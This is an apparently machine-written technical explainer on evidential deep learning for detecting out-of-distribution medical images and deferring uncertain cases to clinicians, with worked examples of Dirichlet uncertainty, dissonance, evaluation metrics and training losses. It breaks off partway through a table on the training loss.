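# Evidential deep learning for detecting out-of-distribution medical images and deferring decisions to clinicians

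## Why a medical image classifier needs a way to say that it does not know

Evidential deep learning trains a neural network to give a measure of how much support it has for each answer. In medical imaging, researchers use it for classifiers that assign a scan or photograph to a diagnosis. In a single run, the network outputs the diagnosis and an uncertainty score derived from a Dirichlet distribution (a probability distribution over sets of class probabilities). A hospital can set a threshold on that score and send every image above it to a clinician, a step known as deferral. Researchers hope that images unlike the training data will get high scores, because an ordinary classifier can misclassify such images without any warning.

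### The forced choice

An image classifier returns one number for each class that its developers chose in advance. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty-inspired open set learning for retinal anomaly identification*, trained classifiers on 6,016 fundus photographs (pictures of the back of the eye), each labelled as normal or as one of eight conditions, such as glaucoma, retinal detachment and diabetic retinopathy. They compared an evidential model with a standard one that, like most classifiers, ended in a softmax layer.

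Softmax turns the raw scores into probabilities. If the raw score for class *k* is $z_k$, its probability is

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

where the sum runs over all the classes, so that the probabilities always add up to one. Suppose the score for glaucoma is 4 and the other eight scores are 0. Since $e^4$ is about 54.6 and $e^0$ is 1, glaucoma gets 54.6 out of 62.6, or 87%. Now subtract 2 from every score, so that glaucoma has 2 and the rest have −2. Glaucoma still gets 87%, because the subtraction shrinks the top and bottom of the fraction by the same factor. Softmax keeps the differences between the scores and throws away their overall level.

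A nine-class classifier divides 100% among its nine conditions for any image, even a photograph of a tenth disease, a badly blurred photograph or a picture of a dog. This would matter less if the highest probability (the classifier's confidence) were reliably low on such images, say near the 11% that an even split would give, but it is often high. Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues (2025), in *OpenMIBOOD*, trained a classifier to recognise surgical instruments in videos of gallbladder operations. Its average confidence was 79% when it labelled familiar frames "grasper", but 94% when it gave the same label to frames from robotic kidney surgery on pigs, with instruments it had no classes for. Deferring the low-confidence cases would have tended to hold back the familiar frames rather than the unfamiliar ones.

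### Four ways for an image to be unfamiliar

An image is in-distribution (ID) if it is of the same kind and class as the training images, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it differs from them in type, quality, source or disease. *A Benchmark of Medical Out of Distribution Detection* (Cao, Huang and colleagues, 2020) splits OOD images into three use cases: inputs unrelated to the task, incorrectly prepared inputs, and inputs missing from training because of how the developers selected the data, such as an unseen disease. The survey *Out-of-distribution Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (Hong, Yue and colleagues, 2024) instead groups OOD images by what has changed. A contextual shift changes the imaging technique or the part of the body, a semantic shift introduces a new disease or other target, and a covariate shift changes the view, image quality, acquisition protocol or patient group.

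Covariate shift includes both ruined photographs and good photographs taken on a different machine, which call for different responses. Separating them gives four cases in total, and Wang and colleagues collected test images for all four.

- **The wrong kind of image.** Their fundus classifier received cross-sectional scans of the retina and 17,125 everyday photographs. No fundus diagnosis of a dog means anything, and Hong and colleagues would reject such inputs without hesitation.
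- **A badly taken image.** The test set held 1,066 fundus photographs that clinicians could not use, because of clouding in the eye, mishandling or overexposure. The organ is right, but the information has gone.
- **The same diseases from another scanner or hospital.** Here the test images were 435 photographs of the same nine conditions from a separate public collection.
- **A disease absent from training.** The five clinics that supplied the training images also supplied 1,380 photographs of retinal diseases outside the nine classes.

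Researchers place such cases on a scale from near OOD, which looks similar to the training data, to far OOD, which does not. Images of the wrong kind are usually far OOD. Images of a disease missing from the training data are usually near OOD, because the photographs are normal except for the lesion. A damaged photograph can fall anywhere in between, depending on the damage. Images from a new scanner are near OOD, when researchers count them as OOD at all.

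Far OOD images should be easier to detect than near OOD images. *A Comparative Study of Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) suggests that telling fundus from non-fundus images may be relatively straightforward, because hospitals take medical images with dedicated devices under standard conditions. The detectors in the 2020 benchmark failed on near OOD images. Cao and colleagues trained a chest X-ray classifier on ten findings and held out four others, including collapsed lung and enlarged heart. No detector they tried recognised X-rays of the held-out findings significantly better than chance.

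The scale from near to far OOD is a convention, though, and researchers divide it differently. Gutbrod and colleagues count brain CT scans as near OOD for a classifier of MRI scans. The patients and diagnoses are the same, but CT forms images so differently that the features the classifier relies on may not match. Hong and colleagues would call the change of technique a contextual shift, which puts it in the same group as non-medical pictures. Similarity to the training data also does not alone determine how hard an image is to detect. Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026) found in *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* that a widely used detector on a skin lesion classifier picked up red ink marks, which resemble the lesions, much better than black ones.

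### Should a new scanner trigger a deferral?

Diabetic retinopathy is the same disease whichever camera records it. If the classifier is still accurate on images from a new camera, it should give a diagnosis. A detector that flagged every image from that camera would send all of a new hospital's cases back to its clinicians. Some researchers conclude that OOD detection should look only for new classes, and that better training should handle covariate shift, such as a change of camera.

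Anthony and colleagues reject that position for high-risk uses. They argue that a covariate shift can hide or distort the features on which the diagnosis depends, and that a correct label reached by coincidence is not trustworthy. Gutbrod and colleagues take an intermediate position. They call images with such a shift "covariate-shifted in-distribution" and score them separately, but they still want detectors to find them, because privacy rules often limit training data so tightly that a hospital cannot rely on the classifier to generalise.

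The disagreement is partly about facts that a hospital can check, chiefly how accurate the classifier stays on images from the new source. The standard model of Wang and colleagues had an average F1 score, which combines the share of true cases found with the share of positive calls that are right, of 92.2% on held-out images from the original clinics and 80.7% on the 435 outside photographs. A classifier with that drop is still useful but makes too many errors to run unchecked, so the sensible policy is to accept some of its predictions on the new source and defer the rest. The hospital therefore needs a score that separates the images the classifier can read from those it can't, which is harder than detecting that the camera has changed.

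### Two kinds of uncertainty

A classifier's prediction can be uncertain for two reasons. Aleatoric uncertainty is inherent in the case, as when the edge of a skin lesion fades into the surrounding skin and experts disagree about the same image. Epistemic uncertainty comes from gaps in what the model has learned, for example when a fundus photograph shows a rare disease that was missing from the training set. *MedFormer-UR* (2026) attributes aleatoric uncertainty to image noise, low contrast and disagreement between readers, and epistemic uncertainty to rare diseases, small datasets and changes of scanner.

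A softmax classifier outputs a single set of probabilities, which does not separate ambiguity in the image from the network's lack of knowledge. An even split between two retinal diseases may mean that the photograph shows signs of each, or that the network has no basis for choosing. A clinician would want to know which, and so would a developer, since more data can help only with the second problem.

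Young (2026) proves in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* that whether more data removes epistemic uncertainty depends on where the data comes from, even though epistemic uncertainty is usually defined as the kind that more data removes. In Young's example, a hidden coin flip decides the correct label, but only in a region from which the training set never draws. Any amount of further data from outside that region leaves the uncertainty at one bit, but a single labelled example from inside it removes the uncertainty. Similarly, a network trained on photographs of nine eye conditions may learn nothing about a tenth from ten thousand more photographs of those nine.

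### What it costs to measure uncertainty by repetition

Before evidential networks, two methods already gave deep classifiers an estimate of epistemic uncertainty, and both remain standard points of comparison.

Developers normally use dropout, which randomly switches off some of a network's units, only during training. Monte Carlo dropout also uses it at prediction time and runs the same image through the network many times. The average of the runs is the prediction, and their spread is the measure of uncertainty.

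A deep ensemble is a set of networks trained separately, typically from different random starting points, and applied to the same image. The more their predictions differ, the higher the uncertainty.

Monte Carlo dropout and ensembles take more computing time because they need several passes per image. Anthony and colleagues used 30 passes per image for Monte Carlo dropout and five networks for the ensemble. *High performance white blood cell classification using ensemble CNNs* combines the two methods, with 20 passes through each network, so three networks would need 60 passes for one blood cell. An evidential network needs a single pass, and Wang and colleagues measured theirs at 0.34 milliseconds per image. Agreement within an ensemble can also be misleading, because Young proves that, under some training regimes, the members come to agree completely while the epistemic uncertainty does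 not change.

### Counting hits and false alarms

Two measures are commonly used to evaluate uncertainty scores. The first is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which here is the probability that a randomly chosen out-of-distribution (OOD) image gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen in-distribution (ID) image. For example, three OOD images with scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 and four ID images with scores of 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05 form twelve pairs. The OOD image has the higher score in every pair except 0.3 against 0.5, so the AUROC is 11/12, or about 0.92. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

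When low confidence is used to detect unfamiliar images, an AUROC below 0.5 means that the model tends to be more confident on unfamiliar images than on familiar ones. *PROTON* (Das, Wasalathilaka and colleagues, 2026) tested the softmax confidence of FLAIR, a model that matches eye photographs to written disease names. The familiar classes were normal eyes and diabetic retinopathy. Low confidence detected everyday photographs with an AUROC of 0.764, and untrained diseases (glaucoma and age-related macular degeneration) with 0.539, barely above chance. For ultra-wide-field eye photographs, which come from a different type of camera, the AUROC was 0.424. Das and colleagues explain that these photographs show the same diseases as ordinary ones, so confidence stays high. This is a failure of OOD detection, but whether it would harm a patient depends on whether the diagnoses were right, which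 this AUROC does not measure.

Softmax can fail to detect far OOD images as well. On the surgical videos of Gutbrod and colleagues, its AUROC was 0.50 for near OOD images and 0.33 for far OOD images, which came from bowel endoscopy and cataract surgery.

The second metric is the false positive rate at 95% detection. Suppose a test set has 20 out-of-distribution (OOD) images and 100 in-distribution (ID) images, and the threshold on the OOD score is lowered until 19 of the 20 OOD images exceed it. If 30 of the ID images also exceed it, the rate is 30%. In a screening service with 10,000 ID images and 20 OOD images, the same threshold would send 3,000 ID images to clinicians to catch 19 OOD images.

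Papers use the label FPR@95 for two different quantities. One is the share of in-distribution (ID) images wrongly flagged when the threshold is set to catch 95% of out-of-distribution (OOD) images, which measures wasted clinician time. Gutbrod and colleagues instead set the threshold to accept 95% of ID images and report the share of OOD images wrongly accepted. If 8 of 20 OOD images are accepted, their figure is 40%. The two numbers can differ widely for the same detector.

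### Familiar images, wrong answers

Most images that a classifier receives in use are familiar, and it misclassifies some of these too. Finding these errors is a separate task from OOD detection. A classifier that is 95% accurate on 1,000 photographs makes 50 mistakes, and if the photographs are all familiar, a perfect OOD detector would flag none of them. Conversely, an image from a new scanner may be OOD, yet the classifier may still diagnose it correctly.

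A method that is good at detecting out-of-distribution images may not be good at detecting a classifier's errors. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker, 2022) compared how well nine confidence scores ranked a classifier's errors below its correct answers on six medical datasets, from breast ultrasound to retinal photographs. The nine included Monte Carlo dropout, deep ensembles and a method with a good record in out-of-distribution detection. None of the more advanced scores consistently beat plain softmax confidence. The study did not test an evidential network, so its result is reason for caution about evidential methods but does not show how well they would perform.

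Softmax works here despite its overconfidence because only the ranking of cases matters. Bernhardt and colleagues simulated two models that give identical answers, one with accurate confidence values and the other with the same values compressed into the range from 90% to 100%. The second model's average calibration error is 0.45, against 0.02 for the first, yet both reach an AUROC of 0.82 for spotting errors because they rank the cases in the same order. Only the threshold has to change. The "grasper" frames are a worse problem because the unfamiliar images tended to rank above the familiar ones in confidence, and rescaling the confidence values cannot change that order.

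## From network outputs to evidence and an uncertainty score

An evidential network keeps the overall level of its raw scores, which softmax discards, and uses it to measure the total support for all possible answers. Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir introduced the method in *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty* (2018). They left the image-processing layers unchanged, replaced the final softmax step and changed the training loss to match.

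### From raw scores to evidence

The network replaces softmax with a function that never returns a negative number, and the result for class *k* is the evidence $e_k$. Sensoy and colleagues used ReLU, which leaves positive scores alone and sets negative ones to zero. Many later networks use softplus, $e_k = \ln(1 + \exp(z_k))$, a smoothed ReLU that is always above zero. A raw score $z_k$ of 2 gives evidence of 2 under ReLU and 2.13 under softplus, while a score of −2 gives 0 and 0.13.

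Softmax gives the same probabilities for both sets of nine scores, the first with 4 for glaucoma and 0 for every other class, and the second with 2 for glaucoma and −2 for the others. But total evidence falls from 4 for the first set to 2 for the second with ReLU, and from 9.6 to 3.1 with softplus.

Some networks use the exponential function instead, which turns the same two sets of scores into totals of 62.6 and 8.5. *A Comprehensive Survey on Evidential Deep Learning and Its Applications* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a comparison in which ReLU did worst and the exponential best. ReLU discards the information in negative scores, and the network then learns nothing from a training image with no evidence for any class.

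A single set of raw scores can therefore yield a total of 4, 9.6 or 62.6, depending on the function. Each network adapts its raw scores to its own function during training, so evidence has no common unit across networks. The network computes evidence from the pixels, and the training loss determines how large the values grow, so evidence of 18 for glaucoma does not mean that the network has matched the photograph to 18 known cases.

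### From evidence to the uncertainty score

The rest is arithmetic. With *K* classes,

$$\alpha_k = e_k + 1, \qquad S = \sum_k \alpha_k = K + \sum_k e_k$$

$$p_k = \frac{\alpha_k}{S}, \qquad b_k = \frac{e_k}{S}, \qquad u = \frac{K}{S}$$

Here $p_k$ is the probability of class *k*, $b_k$ is the belief in it, *S* is the strength and *u* is the uncertainty score, often called vacuity or uncertainty mass.

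Suppose a classifier sorts fundus photographs into glaucoma, diabetic retinopathy and normal. For one photograph, it outputs evidence of 18, 1 and 1. Adding one to each gives 19, 2 and 2, so their sum *S* is 23. The probability of glaucoma is 19/23, or 0.83, and the other two classes get 0.09 each. The beliefs are 18/23, 1/23 and 1/23, and the uncertainty *u* is 3/23, or 0.13.

The beliefs and *u* add to one because the total evidence plus *K* is *S*. Each class's probability is its belief plus an equal share of *u*, so the probability of glaucoma is 18/23 + 1/23 = 19/23. If the network outputs no evidence for any class, all the beliefs are zero, *u* is 1 and each class has a probability of 1/*K*. As the total evidence grows, *u* falls towards zero.

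### What the Dirichlet distribution describes

The numbers $\alpha_k$ are the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution. To picture it for three classes, draw a triangle whose corners stand for certain glaucoma, certain diabetic retinopathy and certainly normal. Every point in the triangle is one possible set of three probabilities. The centre is an even three-way split, and the middle of an edge is an even split between two classes with the third ruled out. A softmax classifier marks a single point. An evidential network spreads a density over the whole triangle, and $p_k$ is the average position of that density. The density at a point is

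$$\text{Dir}(p \mid \alpha) = \frac{1}{B(\alpha)} \prod_k p_k^{\alpha_k - 1}$$

where $B(\alpha)$ is a constant that makes the total equal to one. Since $\alpha_k - 1$ is the evidence, zero evidence makes every exponent zero and the density flat, so that all sets of probabilities are equally likely. Evidence for glaucoma alone piles the density up in the glaucoma corner. Equal and strong evidence for all three classes gives a sharp peak in the centre.

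A statistician would get the same distribution by counting labelled cases. *Prior and Posterior Networks* (Ulmer, Hardmeier and Frellsen, 2021) describes the rule, which is to start from a Dirichlet distribution and add the number of observed cases in each class to that class's parameter. For example, observing 18 glaucoma cases, one of diabetic retinopathy and one normal eye would change the parameters of a flat distribution from 1, 1 and 1 to 19, 2 and 2. The evidential network outputs the parameters directly, without counting cases.

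A higher strength concentrates the density more tightly around its average. With parameters 19, 2 and 2, the probability of glaucoma has a standard deviation of 0.08 around 0.83. With parameters 190, 20 and 20, the average is the same, but the standard deviation drops to 0.02 and *u* from 0.13 to 0.013. Class probabilities alone therefore don't determine *u*. *Predictive Uncertainty Estimation via Prior Networks* (Malinin and Gales, 2018) shows that the output of an ordinary softmax classifier is exactly the average of a Dirichlet distribution with $\alpha_k = \exp(z_k)$. Ordinary training rewards only a correct average, so the strength can take any value and carries no information.

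In a small demonstration, Ulmer and colleagues trained an evidential network, an ensemble of 50 networks and a Monte Carlo dropout model to tell three species of iris apart by their petal measurements. For a test point far from all the training flowers, the evidential network gave an almost flat density, while the other two methods leaned towards two of the species. But for a point in a gap between two species, the evidential network put most of its density on one of them, so a lack of nearby training data does not guarantee a flat distribution.

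### Dempster–Shafer theory and subjective logic

The terms "evidence" and "belief" come from Dempster–Shafer theory, which lets a reasoner assign belief to sets of answers as well as to single answers. Belief assigned to the set of all possible answers means "I do not know". Audun Jøsang developed a variant called subjective logic, in which an opinion has three parts: a belief for each answer, a single uncertainty mass, and a base rate for each answer, which is its probability without any evidence.

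*Multi-Source Fusion Operations in Subjective Logic* (2018) treats an opinion as accumulated evidence, for example about a die. Each throw adds to the belief in the face that came up, and the remaining uncertainty is divided among the faces according to their base rates. Dempster–Shafer theory has no such base rates, and Gao and colleagues give this as the difference between the two systems. In subjective logic, an opinion with little evidence relies mostly on the base rates.

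Jøsang had already shown that each such opinion corresponds to one Dirichlet distribution. Sensoy and colleagues added a neural network that produces the evidence. In their example, a ten-class classifier assigns a belief of 0.8 to the first class and 0 to the others. The uncertainty is 0.2, the Dirichlet strength is 10/0.2 = 50, and the evidence for the first class is 50 × 0.8 = 40.

### Why the parameters are evidence plus one

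The 1 in $\alpha_k = e_k + 1$ is a choice. In subjective logic, $\alpha_k = e_k + a_k W$, where $a_k$ is the base rate of class $k$ and $W$ sets how much the base rates count. Sensoy and colleagues set every $a_k$ to $1/K$ and $W$ to $K$, so $a_k W = 1$.

Gao and colleagues argue that subjective logic does not require *W* to equal *K*, and they favour letting developers tune it. On the glaucoma photograph with evidence of 18, 1 and 1, raising *W* from 3 to 10 raises *u* from 0.13 to 0.33. *Variational Inference for Evidential Deep Learning* (2026) proves that the standard choice, which adds one to each class's evidence, minimises an upper bound on its own model's error on new data. That is a reason to keep the default, although the setting with the lowest bound need not have the lowest error. Once a network is trained, changing *W* does not change how images rank by uncertainty, because *u*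 falls as total evidence rises whatever the value of *W*. The choice matters during training, where the class probabilities in the loss depend on it.

The number of classes also affects *u*. Total evidence of 20 gives a *u* of 3/23, or 0.13, in a three-class model and 9/29, or 0.31, in a nine-class model. A threshold of 0.3 therefore corresponds to different amounts of evidence in models with different numbers of classes. *Rethinking Vacuity for OOD Detection in Evidential Deep Learning* (McNamara, 2026) shows that this effect can inflate measured OOD detection. Published code for evidential language models scored familiar multiple-choice questions with four classes and unfamiliar ones with five, although nearly all of the questions in two of the unfamiliar sets had four options. On one of these sets, the AUROC of *u* for picking out the unfamiliar questions was 0.855. With four classes for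 both familiar and unfamiliar questions, it was 0.546, close to chance.

McNamara also proves that adding the same number of empty classes to every example leaves the AUROC unchanged. A medical classifier with a fixed list of diagnoses therefore avoids this error within a single test, but a hospital that adds a diagnosis would have to set its threshold again.

### Three photographs

The same three-class classifier receives two more photographs. It assigns the first evidence of 10 for glaucoma, 10 for diabetic retinopathy and 0 for normal. It assigns the second 0.2, 0.1 and 0, in the same order. The table also lists three further scores that researchers compute from the Dirichlet distribution.

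| | Clear | Conflicting | Low-evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | 18, 1, 1 | 10, 10, 0 | 0.2, 0.1, 0 |
| Strength *S* | 23 | 23 | 3.3 |
| Class probabilities | 0.83, 0.09, 0.09 | 0.48, 0.48, 0.04 | 0.36, 0.33, 0.30 |
| Uncertainty score *u* | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.91 |
| Dissonance | 0.10 | 0.87 | 0.06 |
| Predictive entropy (nats) | 0.58 | 0.84 | 1.10 |
| Mutual information (nats) | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.25 |

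The clear and the conflicting photographs have the same *u* because *u* depends only on the total evidence, which is 20 units for both. It rises when evidence is missing, but not when evidence conflicts. A clinic that deferred cases based on *u* alone would therefore issue an automatic diagnosis for the conflicting photograph, even though the evidence supports glaucoma and diabetic retinopathy equally.

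### Dissonance

Dissonance measures the conflict that *u* misses. Hu, Ou and colleagues (2020), in *Multidimensional Uncertainty-Aware Evidential Neural Networks*, take the formula from subjective logic. It begins with the balance between two beliefs,

$$\text{Bal}(j,k) = 1 - \frac{|b_j - b_k|}{b_j + b_k}$$

which is 1 when they are equal and 0 when either of them is zero. Dissonance is then

$$\text{Diss} = \sum_k b_k \, \frac{\sum_{j \neq k} b_j \, \text{Bal}(j,k)}{\sum_{j \neq k} b_j}$$

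Each class contributes its belief multiplied by its average balance against the other classes, and classes with more belief count more in that average.

In the conflicting photograph, the balance between glaucoma and diabetic retinopathy is 1, so each contributes its full belief of 0.43 and the dissonance is 0.87. In the clear photograph, the balance between glaucoma and either rival is only 0.11, and the dissonance is 0.10. The low-evidence photograph has a fairly even balance of 0.67, but its beliefs add up to just 0.09, so there is little belief to conflict and the dissonance is 0.06. Since no balance exceeds 1, dissonance cannot exceed 1 − *u*, so an image cannot have both high dissonance and high *u*.

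Researchers disagree about what kind of uncertainty dissonance is. *A Survey on Uncertainty Reasoning and Quantification for Decision Making* (2022) classifies it as epistemic because more evidence can reduce it, whereas Gao and colleagues see it as a mixture of epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. The second view seems to fit diagnosis better. More training data might help the network distinguish two similar diseases, but if a patient has both and the classifier allows only one label, the conflict will remain.

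### Predictive entropy and mutual information

Predictive entropy, $H = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$, measures how evenly the class probabilities are spread. For three classes, it ranges from 0, when one class has all the probability, to 1.10, when the split is even. To two decimals, the entropy is 1.10 for the low-evidence photograph and 0.84 for the conflicting one.

Entropy differs between these two photographs only because the conflict involves just two of the three classes. Hu and colleagues compare Dirichlet parameters of (50, 50, 50) with (1, 1, 1). The entropy is 1.10 for both, although *u* is 0.02 for the first and 1 for the second. Entropy depends only on the class probabilities, so, like softmax, it cannot distinguish conflicting evidence from a lack of evidence.

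Mutual information recovers some of what entropy loses. Draw a set of probabilities at random from the Dirichlet distribution, compute its entropy, and repeat until the average settles. Mutual information is the predictive entropy minus this average. If the distribution is narrow, every draw resembles the mean and the difference is close to zero. Ulmer and colleagues give an exact formula, so the network needs no actual draws:

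$$I = -\sum_k \frac{\alpha_k}{S}\left(\ln\frac{\alpha_k}{S} - \psi(\alpha_k + 1) + \psi(S + 1)\right)$$

where ψ is the digamma function, a standard function in numerical software. For the clear photograph the result is 0.58 − 0.54 = 0.04, for the conflicting one 0.84 − 0.80 = 0.04, and for the low-evidence one 1.10 − 0.85 = 0.25. With three classes and no evidence at all it is 0.27, so 0.25 is nearly as high as it goes. On these photographs mutual information gives the same verdict as *u*, on a different scale.

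The average entropy that this formula subtracts often serves as a measure of aleatoric uncertainty, but unlike dissonance, it can also be high when the network lacks information. In the example it is highest, at 0.85, for the photograph about which the network has almost no information, and 0.80 for the photograph with a real conflict. The 0.85 does not show that the image is ambiguous, because the network has no basis for judging whether it is ambiguous or clear.

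### A ceiling on the score for confident predictions

Confidence limits how high *u* can be. Hasan, Martuza and Alghamdi (2026), in *Evidential Uncertainty in Blood-Smear Image Classification*, prove that if the confidence is *c*, then

$$u \leq \frac{K(1-c)}{K-1}$$

Adding 1 to each class's evidence gives every class a parameter of at least 1, and so a probability of at least 1/*S*, which equals *u*/*K*. The *K* − 1 classes other than the top one therefore have a total probability of at least (*K* − 1)*u*/*K*, which leaves at most 1 − (*K* − 1)*u*/*K* for the top class. Rearranging gives the bound.

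With a confidence of 0.95, *u* cannot exceed 0.10 for two classes or 0.056 for nine. If a clinic defers cases with a *u* above 0.3, it will never defer an image that the network classifies with 95% confidence, however unfamiliar the image is. An evidential network that was 94% confident, as the softmax classifier was on the unfamiliar surgical frames, would have a *u* of at most 0.12, whatever the number of classes. The score therefore gives no separate warning when the network is confident and wrong. It can help only if the network assigns little evidence to the image, which also lowers the confidence.

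The bound also means that high confidence requires a lot of evidence. A network that finds evidence for only one class needs 18 units of it to reach 95% confidence with two classes, 37 with three and 151 with nine.

A low *u*, on the other hand, says nothing about confidence. The conflicting photograph has a *u* of 0.13 and a confidence of 0.48.

### What the score adds to confidence

Suppose a clinic with the three-class classifier defers every photograph with a *u* above 0.5. By the bound, all of them have a confidence below 0.67. A rule that deferred every photograph with a confidence below 0.67 would therefore catch all of them and the conflicting one too, using only the class probabilities. This makes *u* redundant if the only aim is to avoid missing a case.

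It can still improve the order in which images are flagged. A photograph with evidence of 3 for glaucoma and none for anything else has a confidence of 0.67 and a *u* of 0.5. The conflicting photograph is more suspicious than this one when ranked by confidence, but less suspicious when ranked by *u*. If the conflicting photograph shows a familiar kind of eye with signs of two diseases, and the other shows something the network was not trained on, ranking by *u* gives the right order for OOD detection.

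This advantage depends on evidence being spread over several classes. When all the evidence is for one class, the bound becomes an equality, and *u* and confidence rank images identically. The usual training loss penalises evidence for wrong classes, which pushes the network towards this case, so *u* may add less in a well-trained network than the formulas suggest.

The original experiments did not show whether *u* detects unfamiliar images better than the class probabilities do. Sensoy and colleagues trained one network on handwritten digits and tested it on letters, and trained another on five classes of everyday photographs and tested it on five others. They scored all the competing methods by predictive entropy, to treat them alike. Their evidential network did best, which shows that its class probabilities were less overconfident on unfamiliar images.

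Aguilar, Raducanu and colleagues (2023) tested *u* itself in *Continual Evidential Deep Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, using a network that learned 100 classes of everyday images in stages. *u* separated familiar from unfamiliar classes well, while dissonance did so poorly. This is expected from their definitions, since conflict is common among familiar images near the border between two classes. McNamara compared *u* with the top probability on language models and, after correcting the class counts, found both weak on questions resembling the training set.

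The clearest benefit of an evidential classifier is that it can help explain low confidence. *Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) argues that, for a two-class output, such a classifier can distinguish an even split caused by conflicting evidence from one caused by missing evidence. In *Uncertainty-Aware Reliable Text Classification* (2021), Dirichlet parameters of (50, 50) represent conflicting evidence and (1, 1) missing evidence. If the evidence from a photograph conflicts, a clinician could start with the two diseases the classifier names. If there is little evidence, the sensible first step is to check whether the photograph is usable and whether the disease is on the classifier's list. De Jong, Sburlea and Valdenegro-Toro (2026) suggest in *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Biosignal Applications* that clinicians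 may find the distinction between missing and conflicting evidence easier to interpret than that between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty, though they found little research on it in their field.

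## How training shapes the evidence

Training sets the scale of the evidence by adjusting the network's weights to lower a number called the loss, which measures how bad the output is for each labelled image. Sensoy and colleagues gave evidential networks a loss with three terms. For one image it is

$$L = \sum_k (y_k - p_k)^2 + \sum_k \frac{p_k(1-p_k)}{S+1} + \lambda_t\,\mathrm{KL}\big[\mathrm{Dir}(\tilde{\alpha})\,\|\,\mathrm{Dir}(1,\dots,1)\big]$$

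Here $y_k$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The weight $\lambda_t$ grows over the first epochs (passes through the training set). The vector $\tilde{\alpha}$ holds the Dirichlet parameters, with the correct class's parameter reset to 1. The last term is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero when the two are identical.

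### Squared error and variance

The first two terms together give the average squared distance between the label and a set of probabilities drawn from the Dirichlet distribution. The first is the squared error of the mean probabilities, and the second is the variance of the drawn probabilities, which shrinks as the strength *S* grows.

The photograph with evidence of 18 for glaucoma, 1 for diabetic retinopathy and 1 for normal has a loss of 0.06 if the label is glaucoma, the sum of a squared error of 0.045 and a variance of 0.013. If the label is diabetic retinopathy, the loss is 1.54. If the network had no evidence for any class, the loss would be 0.83 whatever the label. Because a confident wrong answer has a higher loss than no evidence, training pushes the network to produce little evidence for training images that it cannot classify.

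Sensoy and colleagues prove that the variance is always smaller than the squared error for each class, so fitting the label takes priority over narrowing the distribution. They also prove that the squared error falls when the correct class gains evidence or the strongest wrong class loses evidence.

They also considered two losses based on the logarithm of the probabilities, but rejected them because they produced excessively high beliefs and less stable results. The squared error can perform poorly on harder tasks, however. In *Learn to Accumulate Evidence from All Training Samples*, Pandey and Yu (2023) trained softplus networks on CIFAR-100, a collection of small everyday photographs in 100 classes. Accuracy was 15.7% with the squared-error loss and 74.5% with a logarithmic one. They attribute the difference to the upper limit on the squared-error loss, which is about 2 however wrong the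 answer is.

### The penalty on wrong evidence

The first two terms still leave some evidence for wrong classes. In Sensoy and colleagues' example, a network learns that a large circle is evidence for the digit zero, but some sixes contain the same circle. If there are few such sixes, reducing the evidence from the circle would raise the loss on the many zeros by more than it lowers the loss on the sixes, so the network keeps assigning those sixes some evidence for zero.

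The KL term directly penalizes evidence for the wrong classes. It sets the labelled class's parameter to 1, then compares the resulting Dirichlet distribution with the flat one, which represents no evidence. For the photograph above, labelled glaucoma, the parameters 19, 2 and 2 become 1, 2 and 2, and the penalty is 0.32. If the label were diabetic retinopathy, they would become 19, 1 and 2, and the penalty would be 2.94. The penalty is zero only when the wrong classes have no evidence.

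Masking resets the correct class's parameter to 1, which keeps its evidence out of the penalty. Without masking, the correctly labelled glaucoma photograph would incur a penalty of 2.48, mostly because of the evidence for the correct class, and training would push a well-supported diagnosis back towards uncertainty.

The weight of the penalty also increases gradually. Sensoy and colleagues set $\lambda_t = \min(1, t/10)$, where *t* is the epoch number. Early in training the network misclassifies many images, and a full penalty could push the evidence for them toward zero before the network has learned to tell the classes apart. Hasan and colleagues number their epochs from zero, so their first epoch has no penalty and their eleventh is the first at full strength.

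It is less clear whether the penalty helps. In *Revisiting Essential and Nonessential Settings of Evidential Deep Learning*, Chen, Gao and Xu (2024) trained networks with and without it on CIFAR-10, a set of everyday photographs in ten classes, and tested them on six collections of unfamiliar images. They measured detection by AUPR, the area under the precision–recall curve, which, like AUROC, is higher when the score better separates familiar from unfamiliar images.

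| | With the KL penalty | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence for the correct class, familiar images | 283 | 1,123 |
| Evidence for wrong classes, familiar images | 1.7 | 49 |
| Evidence on unfamiliar images | 29 | 471 |
| Accuracy on familiar images | 88.5% | 90.2% |
| AUPR for detecting unfamiliar images | 82.3% | 84.5% |

With ten classes, evidence of 29 gives an uncertainty score *u* of 0.26, and evidence of 471 gives 0.02. The penalty therefore raised the score on unfamiliar images to a level that a clinic might notice. But it also raised the score on familiar images, and the score separated the two groups slightly less well, which changing the threshold cannot fix.

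Sensoy and colleagues meant the penalty to remove evidence on images that the network cannot classify, but Chen and colleagues object that it acts on every training image, including those the network classifies correctly. A badly written 3 resembles an 8, so some evidence for 8 is reasonable. Likewise, when an eye shows signs of two diseases but has only one label, some evidence for the unlabeled disease is reasonable. Training the network to produce none removes the conflict that dissonance is supposed to measure.

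Hasan and colleagues compared versions with and without the penalty on blood smears, using four classes that covered benign cells and leukaemia subtypes. They trained each version five times and tested it on 3,242 images from another collection, which they blurred, brightened, recoloured or covered in noise. Averaged over these distortions, accuracy was 76.3% with the penalty and 77.3% without it, while the AUROC for spotting errors was about 0.015 higher with the penalty. It remains unclear whether the penalty helps in medical imaging, because with only five runs their statistical test could not have reached significance however large the difference.

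### Correct evidence without a limit

Masking leaves nothing in the loss to limit evidence for the correct class. With three classes, suppose the network finds evidence *c* for the correct class and none for the others. The KL term is then zero, and the loss is

$$L(c) = \frac{6}{(3+c)^2} + \frac{2(3+2c)}{(3+c)^2(4+c)}$$

| Evidence *c* | Confidence | Uncertainty score *u* | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
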